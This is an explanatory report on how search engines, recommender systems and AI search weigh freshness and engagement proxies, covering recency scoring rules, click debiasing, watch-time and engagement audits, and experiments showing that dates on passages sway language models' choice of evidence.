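Another method sorts documents into age groups and compares the best of each. Ragie's *Retrievals* describes such a rule in detail. Ragie sells a service for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages found by a search, and customers can turn the recency rule on or off for each request.

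The rule gives each time window a weight: 1.0 for the last hour, 0.9 for the last 24 hours, 0.8 for the last week, 0.7 for the last four weeks, and 0.6 for anything older. In each window, the system retrieves the best passages by embedding similarity and by BM25, rescales both sets of scores, and averages them. It then stretches the averages so that the best passage in the window gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

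$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Finally, it multiplies each passage's score by the window's weight and merges the lists. A passage can fall in several windows, since anything from the last hour is also from the last 24 hours. Such a passage keeps its highest score.

Suppose a search finds three passages from the last hour and three that are more than four weeks old, with nothing in between. To keep the arithmetic short, assume BM25 spaces the passages in the same proportions as similarity does:

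| Passage | Similarity | Normalised in its window | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New B | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New C | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Old A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Old B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Old C | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two passages that barely match the query rank above one that matches it very well. Old C is more similar to the query than any of the new passages, but its final score is zero.

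The stretching causes this problem because it discards the information that all the new passages were poor. Without it, multiplying similarity by the weight would give Old A a score of 0.54 and New A 0.20. The extreme case is a window with a single passage. Ragie's rule assigns 1.0 whenever all the scores in a window are equal, so a lone passage from the last hour gets the highest possible score whatever its content.

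Ragie says it normalises scores so that a highly relevant passage from an older window can beat a less relevant one from a newer window. This works in the middle of the list, where Old A would beat any new passage with a normalised score below 0.6. But an older passage cannot take first place, because the best passage in the last-hour window always scores 1.0 and nothing older can score more than 0.9. If the language model receives ten passages, Old A, the best match, will still be among them and the weak ones may do little harm, but Old A will be left out if the model receives only two. A minimum similarity for entering a window would prevent the worst cases, but the documented steps do not include one.

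### Applying the boost only to some queries

All these rules can improve results for a question about this morning's news but worsen them for one about the First World War. In *Learning to Rank for Freshness and Relevance* (2011), Dai, Shokouhi and Davison observe that freshness and relevance are closely related for some topics, such as news, and more independent for queries where time matters little. Optimising one can then make the other worse. The usual solution is gating, in which the system estimates whether a query is time-sensitive and applies the freshness boost only if it is.

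*Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (Dong, 2010) presented a Yahoo design in which a classifier picks out time-sensitive queries and a ranker trained for such queries orders their results. A related patent that Yahoo filed in October 2009, *Incorporating recency in network search using machine learning* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2014), describes two complete rankers. One uses features such as a page's age, the time when the crawler discovered a link to it, and a recent rise in its clicks. The other has no recency features, so a page's date cannot directly affect the order of results for a query like "French red wine".

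To decide which ranker to use, the system looks for a sudden rise in interest. It builds a simple language model of the queries that people typed in the current period, such as the last hour, and compares it with models of earlier periods, such as the previous hour, the same hour yesterday, and the same hour a week ago. The "buzz" of a query $q$ is its largest rise in log probability:

$$\text{buzz}(q) = \max_i \left[\log P(q \mid M_{\text{now}}) - \log P(q \mid M_i)\right]$$

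If a query normally makes up one in ten million queries and now makes up one in 100,000, its buzz is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The system calculates a similar value from newly published pages, combines the two, and treats the query as time-sensitive if the total passes a threshold. "Hurricane Katrina" would have passed the threshold in August 2005 and later fallen below it, so the same query can go to one ranker this week and the other next month.

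Sudden interest is a proxy for needing recent pages, and it produces both false alarms and misses. In the patent's example of a false alarm, an actor dies and many people search for the actor's old films, but they have little use for new pages about those films. Human judges were therefore told not to count every rise in searches as breaking news, and the system's weights and threshold come from their judgements. The proxy also misses queries that always need fresh results. An engineer who had worked on the problem at Ask.com and Bing gave the example of stock quotations in a blog post with the same title as Dong's talk, *Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (2010). People look up share prices every day, so the probability of the query hardly changes and its buzz stays close to zero.

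In the Yahoo design, human judges also account for freshness when they grade the training data. A judge first grades how relevant a page is to the query, then adjusts the grade for how recent the page is, so an on-topic but outdated news story gets a lower grade. The TREC grades described earlier don't account for dates. The special ranker learns from the Yahoo grades how much age matters, so nobody has to choose a decay rate in advance.

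With a yes-or-no gate, the system must still decide whether an ambiguous query needs fresh results. Someone who types "earthquake" may want today's news or advice on securing a bookcase. *Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* (2024), which first appeared at a 2011 conference, proposes mixing both kinds of result when the intent is uncertain, and increasing freshness in proportion to the probability that the user needs recent content. If the additive rule's freshness bonus is multiplied by that probability, the 10-hour-old page from the earlier example overtakes the better match only when the probability is above about 0.39. At a probability of 0.1, the page scores 0.64 and stays well behind.

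### Google's freshness systems

Google calls its version of gating "query deserves freshness". Search Engine Journal traces the name to a 2007 interview with Amit Singhal, then a senior Google engineer. According to an early press account quoted by Search Engine Journal, the system used activity on news sites and blogs, along with Google's own stream of queries, to determine whether a topic was "hot". Yahoo's patent uses much the same two sources.

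Google meant its 2011 update to match the freshness of results to each query. In *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011), Singhal wrote that a search for "olympics" should bring up the next Games, even if the user doesn't type a year. He added that for a fast tomato sauce recipe, results from a few years ago may still be useful.

Four days after the post, Google added that the 35 percent figure counted every search in which at least one result on the page had changed. Google usually counts only changes that an average user would notice, and by that standard the figure was 6 to 10 percent of searches, depending on the language and the Google domain. Neither figure measures how often the new order was better.

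Google (2022) later gathered its public descriptions of ranking systems into a single guide, which now refers to more than one "query deserves freshness" system. In one of Google's examples, a search for "earthquake" might ordinarily bring up material on preparation, but may bring up news articles if an earthquake has just happened. In another, people searching for a newly released film probably want recent reviews rather than articles from the start of production.

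These statements show that Google has tied freshness to the query for many years, but they don't include a formula, a rate of decay or a count of misclassified queries. The omission is partly deliberate. In Google's *Ten recent algorithm changes* (2011), the engineer Matt Cutts wrote that the company had chosen to describe those changes partly because they were "less susceptible to gaming". Publishers who knew the exact rule could adjust their dates to fit it.

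### Outside observations of ChatGPT

Most of what outsiders know about freshness settings in ChatGPT comes from data that its website sends to a user's browser. In *I Found It in the Code, Science Proved It in the Lab*, Yesilyurt (2025) reported finding a configuration in August 2025 with the line `use_freshness_scoring_profile: true`. The name of a reranker and the line `enable_query_intent: true` appeared next to it. Yesilyurt works at Peec AI, a company that measures how visible brands are in AI search.

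If the report is accurate, ChatGPT's search had a setting with that name, and it was on. The line doesn't show how large the effect was, whether it was a bonus or a factor, or which queries it applied to. Yesilyurt goes much further, concluding that freshness is strong enough to override quality and that a question about the causes of the First World War is treated the same as a news query. He relies on experiments by Fang and colleagues, who tested openly available and commercial language models on their own reranking task, not ChatGPT's search. The setting for query intent could just as well be part of a gate that prevents the behaviour he describes.

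A year later, Search Engine Journal published observations of the searches themselves. Its author asked ChatGPT eight questions on 20 August 2026 and read the search commands in his browser traffic. Four days earlier, the commands had used a different format. In the new one, a web search could include a number after the query, and the number varied with the subject:

| Subject of the search | Number |
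|---|---|
| Nvidia's share price | 2 |
| Premier League football results | 7 |
| Prices of customer-service software | 30 |
| Nvidia's earnings guidance | 90 |
| Opinions on the same kind of software, on Reddit | 365 |

The author says he has seen no specification and is assuming that the number is a window in days, matched to how quickly an answer goes out of date. The values support this, since they correspond to a week, a month, a quarter and a year, and they increase in a sensible order. An image search for a coffee shop fits less well, because it also had the number 30, which could equally be a limit on the number of pictures.

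If the numbers are time windows, ChatGPT sets them separately for each search and can use several for one question. For the question about live-chat software, it used 30 when searching for vendors' prices and 365 when searching for users' opinions. This is more precise than giving the whole question a single label, and it is reasonable because prices change faster than people's experience of a product. It also makes it less plausible that the system treats all queries the same way, although these commands and the setting Yesilyurt found may belong to different stages of the system.

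The commands don't show whether the number works as a filter or as a boost. A 30-day filter would exclude a vendor's price page that is still correct but hasn't changed for six weeks. Several of the queries also contained "2026" or the full date, so both the wording and the 30-day window could favor recent pages in the same search.

All of this comes from one paid account in one location on one day. The eight questions covered shopping, local businesses, news and finance, where recent information is usually worth having. A question with a settled answer would test the gate better, because it would show whether ChatGPT leaves the number out.

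## Clicks, watch time and ratings as stand-ins for value

Engineers wrote the freshness rules above by hand. Search engines also learn what to favour from their users' behaviour, as do recommender systems, which pick videos, posts or products for people who may not have typed a query. A click, a minute of watching or a vote becomes the proxy for value, and a ranker trained on it learns whatever affects it. That includes usefulness, but people also click on a page because it is first in the list or has a tempting headline.

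### Correcting clicks for position

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separate the effect of position from the appeal of a page with a simple examination model:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen} \mid \text{rank}) \times P(\text{appears relevant} \mid \text{seen})$$

The first factor depends only on rank, since people are more likely to look at results near the top. The second depends on the page and what the user wants. A relevant page near the bottom gets few clicks because few people see it, and a ranker that treats every missing click as a sign of irrelevance will keep it there.

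Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. The propensity of a result is its probability of being seen, and the method divides each click by it. Suppose the propensity is 1 divided by the rank, as in the main simulations of Joachims and colleagues, and 1,000 people run the same search:

| Page | Rank | Propensity | Clicks | Weight per click | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
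| B | 5 | 0.2 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

Page A gets the most clicks, but only 30 percent of the people who saw it clicked. About 60 percent of those who saw page B clicked (120 of about 200). Correcting the click counts for how many people saw each page puts B first and A last.

Collecting more clicks doesn't remove the bias. Joachims and colleagues simulated clicks on a Yahoo collection of queries with human grades, with about a third of the clicks falling on irrelevant results. As clicks accumulated, a ranker trained with the weights approached the quality of one trained on all the human grades, while the same kind of ranker without the weights hardly improved. With little data, the unweighted ranker did better, because the weighting counts a stray click at rank 10 ten times. Capping the weights reduced that problem.

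The method needs an estimate of how many people look at each rank. To get it, Joachims and colleagues had the engine swap the top result with a lower one for some searches, then compared how often people clicked on the same page in the two positions. If 30 percent of users click on a page at the top and 6 percent click on it at rank 5, rank 5 has a propensity of 0.2 relative to the top. The researchers ran these swaps for a week on a live search engine for scientific articles, and the lowest propensity they estimated was about 0.12. A ranker trained on three weeks of weighted clicks then beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker in a live comparison.

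*Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) notes that clicks in commercial search logs also reflect how results look on the page, invalid clicks and deliberate attacks, any of which may distort the estimated propensities. It instead uses fixed weights calculated from the click rate at each rank, which rise from 1 at the top to 2.51 at rank 10. With those weights, the pages in the table would score 300, 227 and 100, so A would stay first. If the true propensities were 1 divided by the rank, this correction would be much too weak, though that is safer than one that is too strong. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating small propensities, which weakens the correction, did little damage, while underestimating them could be harmful.

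Even perfect weights recover only how relevant a page appears. Joachims and colleagues prove that, given enough data, stray clicks on irrelevant pages do not change which ranker comes out best. But the proof assumes that every irrelevant page has the same chance of attracting a click from someone who sees it. Headlines violate this assumption. If 60 percent of the people who see a misleading headline click on it, but only 40 percent click on a better page's plain headline, the misleading page will still have the higher weighted click count.

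Clicks nonetheless have advantages over human grades. They are cheap and plentiful, and they come from the person who typed the query. For a company's internal documents or someone's own files, clicks may be the only practical source of training data.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

A platform can also respond to bad clicks by choosing a different proxy. In a September 2012 blog post, YouTube said it had designed its search and suggestions to drive views. This rewarded videos that attracted clicks, including from people who then stopped watching, and the post gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. YouTube switched to watch time, the time a viewer spends on the site across a whole session, including on videos watched after the suggested one. It reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It also said it wanted to take up more of the hours that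 households spent on television, and that longer viewing would bring its partners more revenue.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a later version of the system, which predicts expected watch time with weighted logistic regression. Training weights each showing that led to a click by the time watched, and gives each showing without a click a weight of one. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first gets 100 clicks and people watch it for one minute on average, for a total of 100 minutes. The second gets 40 clicks and an average of five minutes, for a total of 200. The model learns odds of $100/900 \approx 0.11$ for the first and $200/960 \approx 0.21$ for the second, close to the true averages of 0.1 and 0.2 minutes per showing. The second video therefore ranks higher, despite getting fewer clicks.

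YouTube applied watch time to suggested videos in March 2012 and to search that October, and described the result of the search change as "less clicking, more watching". A September post had already reported that total viewing time rose immediately after the first changes, as one would expect from a system that had started to select for it. The rise shows that the new ranking did what its designers intended, but the evidence that viewers were happier was the same measure that the ranking was maximising.

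Critics inside and outside the company also faulted YouTube's focus on watch time, according to Fortune (2019). A spokeswoman replied that YouTube had made the 2012 change to reduce deceptive "clickbait", and that in 2016 it had changed its recommendation algorithm to "focus on satisfaction", which it measures using viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 YouTube was working on another metric, "quality watch time", but had not decided how it would work. Google's *How YouTube recommends videos* still lists click-through rate among the signals, alongside how long people watch.

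### Example age

A model trained on several weeks of past viewing learns roughly how popular each video was on average over those weeks, so it can underestimate the current popularity of new videos. Suppose a video came out two days before the end of a 30-day training period and got 1.5 percent of all views on each of those two days. If total viewing is steady, its share over the whole period is $2 \times 1.5/30 = 0.1$ percent, a fifteenth of its current share.

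The 2016 YouTube system corrects this with a feature called "example age". Each training example is a past viewing, and its example age is the time between that viewing and the end of the training period. The network can then learn that the new video had no views at example ages above two days and many below. When the system serves recommendations, it sets example age to zero or slightly negative, so the network predicts what people are watching at the end of the period rather than the average over the whole period. PyImageSearch (2023), a tutorial site, reports that this raises the predicted probability for a recently uploaded video to near its observed value.

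Example age is the age of the training example, not of the video. At serving time it has the same value for every candidate, so a recent upload gets no bonus for being recent. The correction can raise an old video that has suddenly become popular and lower a week-old one that people have stopped watching. This is an advantage over the additive bonus in the previous section, which gives every document of the same age the same boost. The correction also removes the need to choose a decay rate.

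Example age helps the model predict the proxy more accurately but doesn't change the proxy. If people are quick to open new videos that they later feel were a waste of time, the feature helps the model predict that they will open them.

### When people choose what they don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company can misread its users even if it measures their behaviour correctly and cares only about their happiness. They compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. The host is relying on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want.

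Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's judgement as what the person really wants. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, it gets no value from further items. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere. If that time is worth 1 per item and a wanted item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average, the basic version of the model gives:

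$$\text{items per session} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net value} = \frac{\bar{v}-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula comes from items the user wanted, and the second from items consumed on impulse afterwards. With $\bar{v} = 1.5$, two different changes to a platform can look identical in its data:

| Platform | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
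|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14. One removes nearly all the value to the user and the other raises it by about 40 percent, but a company that records only session length cannot tell them apart. If the company keeps increasing $p$, sessions keep getting longer until $p$ passes five sixths, when the net value falls below zero and a user who can foresee this stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

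In their argument, engagement (clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and similar behaviour) is still useful when impulse plays no part. Longer sessions then mean happier users, just as a host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much online content people consume on impulse, as they do chips. To find out, researchers have to ask people what they want and compare the answers with their behaviour.

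### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made that comparison on Twitter (now X). In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. As a measure of stated preference, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

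The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the newest-first selection, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
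| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the newest-first one, which suggests that they preferred it. When asked, however, users preferred the tweets it selected only very slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the newest-first selection. The newest-first timeline ranks by freshness alone, but it draws only on accounts that the user has chosen to follow. Its better result on politics may be due more to those choices than to recency.

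Milli and colleagues then replaced engagement with stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they built a new timeline of the ten that the person most wanted to see. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and political hostility than Twitter's selection. But the reductions in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. The two timelines also did not differ significantly in their effect on readers' feelings about either side.

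Stated preference is therefore also a biased proxy, in this case towards content that people already agree with. The researchers had registered the study's main comparison in advance, but this part was exploratory. The ranking by stated preference also drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones by political opponents that people would be glad to read.

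### Which reactions a platform counts

"Engagement" covers different acts, and a later audit of X suggests that some of them reflect people's values much better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 US users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the basic values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and the researchers compared these with the values participants said they held. Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation between the values the algorithm promoted and participants' own values was −0.15.

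The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Correlations with people's own reactions differed by type:

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Favouriting | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People repost what they endorse, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded reactions, but in ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted favourite. If all the other reactions had counted like favourites, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, and the personal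 reaction data are limited to 961 reactions from 149 people.

Facebook made a similar choice of weights in January 2018, when it announced that its News Feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions". The stated goal was people's wellbeing, and the proxy was reactions such as comments and shares. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that an internal research team warned Facebook in 2018 that its "algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", and that the research was allegedly shut down. The quoted warning concerns Facebook's algorithms in general, so it does not show what effect the new weights had.

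Rathje and colleagues found that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared, and that this mattered far more than emotional language. If so, any ranking that counts shares will tend to promote such posts. But the finding concerns what users share, and people may also see more of this content because they follow accounts that post it, as Milli and colleagues point out about earlier observational work on emotion and engagement. Their audit addresses this by comparing the algorithm's choices with recent tweets from accounts each person already follows.

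None of these researchers proposes giving up engagement data. Favourites and reposts on X did agree with people's values. Stated preferences are also scarce, because few people fill in surveys or press "show less", while every visit produces behavioural data. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already train models to predict survey answers, and that using those predictions in ranking can improve user retention. A company that sells advertising might therefore be able to use both engagement data and predicted survey answers without losing its audience.

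### Votes on AI search answers

Users of AI search engines often read an answer without opening any of the pages behind it, so instead of counting clicks, developers can ask users which of two answers is better. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected such votes on a public website from 18 March to 8 May 2025. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search side by side, and could vote for one. The released data contain 24,069 conversations with 13 models and 12,652 votes, from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

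To find out what went with winning, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $s$ and turns differences into a probability:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the normalised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. $\beta$ was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in citations on this scale corresponds to a win rate of about 55 percent.

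Miroyan and colleagues tested whether more citations simply meant better-supported answers. They took about 800 conversations, downloaded the cited pages, and had a language model label whether each page supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly the same, at 0.285 and 0.273, and each corresponds to winning about 57 percent of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

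The most likely explanation is that voters judge what they can see. They see a row of links immediately, but they have to open and read a page to find out whether it supports a sentence. Their votes, much like clicks in the examination model, therefore reflect how well supported an answer appears. A developer who trained a model on these votes would reward it for adding citations almost regardless of relevance. As with the reward models described earlier, harder optimisation could make this worse.

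Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked. The "irrelevant" label is also fairly broad, since it covers claims that the model inferred from a page and that differ only subtly from what the page says. A swap test that shows people the same answer with and without the irrelevant links could settle whether the links themselves influenced votes.

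Voters also preferred some kinds of source to others. With the number of citations held constant, citing technology sites, community blogs and social media was associated with winning, while citing Wikipedia was associated with losing (a coefficient of −0.071). After reading rejected answers, the researchers suggested that Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad for the question and poorly suited to current events. In one example, a user asking about sports news rejected an answer citing Wikipedia in favour of one citing a news outlet with more recent information. Preferring fresher information is reasonable for a time-sensitive query, but a model that learned from such votes to avoid encyclopedias in general would also avoid them on questions where the date doesn't matter.

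The votes also reflect content. In a separate test on a general chat site, Miroyan and colleagues compared a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could search the web with one that could not, hiding the citations so that they could not influence the votes. Across 544 comparisons, neither version had a significant lead, but on questions that asked for a fact, users preferred the version with search.

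## What a date does to a language model's choice of evidence

A language model can respond to a date without any freshness formula, because the date is part of the text it reads. Experimenters have tested this by changing only the dates on passages. In one study, models tended to switch to passages with newer dates. In another, they tended to answer from the passage whose date was closest to the date in the question. Both habits look like a preference for fresh pages when a question is about today, because the newest date is usually also the closest, but they can lead to different choices when the question is about last summer.

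### Reranking a hundred dated passages

Besides the choice between passages dated 1980 and 2025, Fang and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which seven language models reranked whole lists of results for 53 queries from the 2021 TREC collection and 76 from the 2022 collection. BM25 supplied 100 passages per query, and each model ordered them in windows of ten. The researchers then added a publication date to the start of every passage and had each model rerank the list again.

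They assigned the dates in reverse order of rank. The passage in 100th place got 1 January 2025, the one in 99th place got 1 January 2024, and so on up to the top passage, which got 1 January 1926. Adding the dates should not change the order if a model ignores them, but should reverse it if the model ranks by recency alone.

The main measure is the year shift, which is how much newer the top $K$ places become on average:

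$$\text{year shift} = \frac{(b_1 - a_1) + (b_2 - a_2) + \dots + (b_K - a_K)}{K}$$

Here $a_i$ is the year on the passage in place $i$ before the second reranking, and $b_i$ is the year on the passage in that place afterwards. The experiment with pairs uses a separate measure, the reversal rate, which is the share of pairs in which adding the dates changes the model's choice. The researchers ran this experiment only on the four open models and the 2021 queries because of the cost.

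| Model | Year shift, top ten, 2021 queries | Year shift, top ten, 2022 queries | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.2 | 3.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 1.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9% |

Every model's top ten became newer, and larger models changed less than smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-3.5-turbo moved one passage 95 places, the largest move by any passage. The passage almost certainly moved up, because reranking in windows of ten from the bottom up lets a passage drop by at most nine places.

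### How much of the year shift comes from the dates

A single passage moving into the top ten can produce a year shift of 4.8. The passage in place $r$ has the year $1925 + r$, so a passage that moves up from 58th place to replace the one in 10th adds 48 years to the total for the top ten, or 4.8 years to the average. The smallest shift in the table, 0.8 years, could come from one passage moving up from 18th place.

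The top ten's average date could shift by at most 90 years, if the list were completely reversed and the top ten had dates from 2016 to 2025 instead of 1926 to 1935. Reranking in windows makes that impossible in a single pass. If the windows move up five places at a time, as is typical, a model that sorted purely by date would bring the five newest passages to the top and leave the original top five just below them, for an average shift of 45 years. Measured against those 45 years, the most susceptible model moved about a tenth of the way towards ranking by date alone, and the least susceptible about a fiftieth.

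A more serious problem is that the year shift can't separate a preference for new dates from instability in the ranking. The top ten start with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that enters is newer than the one it replaces, whatever the reason for the change. If a model shuffled all 100 passages at random, every place would have the same expected year, and the top ten would become 45 years newer on average, exactly the same shift as if the model had sorted by date in windows.

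Fang and colleagues report that all the year shifts for the top places are statistically significant. But they test whether the average shift differs from zero, and in this design the shift for the top ten can't be negative. They apply the same test to the average number of places that passages moved, which ranges from 1.8 for GPT-4o to 5.3 for Llama 3 8B. Any movement makes this average positive, and because it doesn't include the direction of each move, it can't show whether newer passages rose.

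They also found that, further down the list, the items in places 11 to 20 became newer with every model, those in places 41 to 60 hardly changed, and those from place 61 down became older. They compare this to a seesaw and take it as a sign that the models treat dates as evidence of relevance. However, random shuffling would also tend to make the upper half newer and the lower half older, because it moves every part of the list towards the average year.

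The paper describes no control run in which the models rerank the passages a second time with the same date on every passage, or with a neutral line of text in place of a date. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. But the second reranking started from the order the first had produced, and every passage now had an extra line, so some passages would probably have moved even if the dates had no effect. Another useful control would put the newest dates at the top. Instability would then make the top ten older, while a preference for new dates would help keep the newest passages in place.

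The paper also does not report whether the new top tens were worse. TREC assessors had already graded many of the passages, so one could compare the grades of the top ten before and after the dates were added. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the lists changed, but not how much relevance they lost, if any.

### Choosing between two equally relevant passages

The pairs are better evidence because the model saw the same two texts in the same order both times, and only the date lines differed. All four models reversed the fewest choices when both passages were irrelevant. Llama 3 70B reversed its choices most often when both were highly relevant, changing 30 percent of those choices and 81 percent for one query.

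Some reversals may not reflect a preference for newer passages. When a model rates two passages almost equally, adding any line might change its choice. The researchers always put the old date on the passage the model had preferred, and they describe no run with the dates swapped or with the same date on both. If 5 percent of choices would change after any such addition, the dates would account for about 4 to 20 percentage points instead of 9 to 25. The 5 percent is a guess, but a control run would have measured the actual rate.

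Human graders had also rated the two passages in each pair as equally relevant, so the test can't show whether a model would choose a fresh irrelevant passage over an old relevant one. Readers would lose little if a model used the date only to settle close calls, but far more if the date outweighed a clear difference in relevance. Fang and colleagues left pairs of unequal relevance to future work, along with date gaps smaller than the 45 years they tested. Few competing web pages are that far apart in age.

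The Qwen2.5 models reversed far fewer choices than the Llama 3 models, and even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed fewer than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at every grade. Training evidently matters as well as size, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a model from 2026 would reverse its choices.

### When the date matches the question

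More recently, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave language models two versions of the same Wikipedia page and asked about a fact that had changed between them. Each version came with the date of its last revision and a collection date, the date on which somebody fetched it. Fetching an old version today does not update it, so the collection date does not show how new the text is or which version is right.

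One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The correct answer was the Boston Bruins. The researchers exchanged two neighbouring collection dates between the versions:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team in the text | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection dates, first arrangement | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
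| Collection dates, second arrangement | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

In the second arrangement, the collection date of the older version matches the date in the question. Across 595 pages, this change cut the share of correct answers by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5 72B's share fell from 77.1 to 28.3 percent, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 51.0 to 3.7 percent. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer. A repeat on 128 other pages produced drops of 38.3 to 53.1 points.

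Oh and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the reranking experiment by using the same texts and the same two dates in both arrangements, so the extra text can't explain the difference between them. They also showed the versions in both orders and averaged the results.

A simple preference for newer dates would have produced the opposite result. In the second arrangement, the newer version also has the later collection date, by one day, so that preference would have led the model to answer "Boston Bruins" more often. The researchers tried several other pairs of dates, and the table compares the results with what such a preference would predict. In every row, the correct answer is in the newer version, and the change is the effect of giving the older version the date closer to the question.

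| Older version's collection date | Newer version's collection date | Change expected if models preferred the latest date | Measured change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the question | One day after | Rise | −37.6 to −51.4 |
| Day of the question | One day before | Fall | −29.0 to −39.6 |
| One day after | One week after | Rise | −28.2 to −38.9 in four models, +1.2 in the fifth |
| Months after | One week later than that | Rise | 0.0 to +2.7 |

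A preference for the earliest collection date doesn't fit the results any better, since it would produce a rise in the second row. The models seem to be sensitive to dates that match the question's date or come close to it. When both collection dates were months after the question, it hardly mattered which one was closer.

Qwen2.5 7B responded strongly to an exact date match but not to a date that was merely closer, so the effect isn't a simple preference for the nearest date. Direction also made some difference. For three of the five models, the loss was 12 to 18 points smaller when the other date fell before the question than when it fell after.

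The habit of trusting a matching collection date comes from ordinary web pages, where it makes sense. A live page fetched on 16 July normally shows what the site said that day. The date becomes misleading when the fetched page is an archived copy. For example, a search tool could store the up-to-date original yesterday and fetch an old mirror of it today, so the outdated copy would have the later collection date.

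Clear explanations in the prompt did not solve the problem. When the researchers explained that both texts were archived revisions and that fetching an old one later doesn't update it, the losses were 42.2 to 57.8 points. When they told the models not to use the collection date to choose between versions, the losses were 37.9 to 50.8 points, about the same as with the original prompt. Renaming the date field or moving it below the text didn't help much either.

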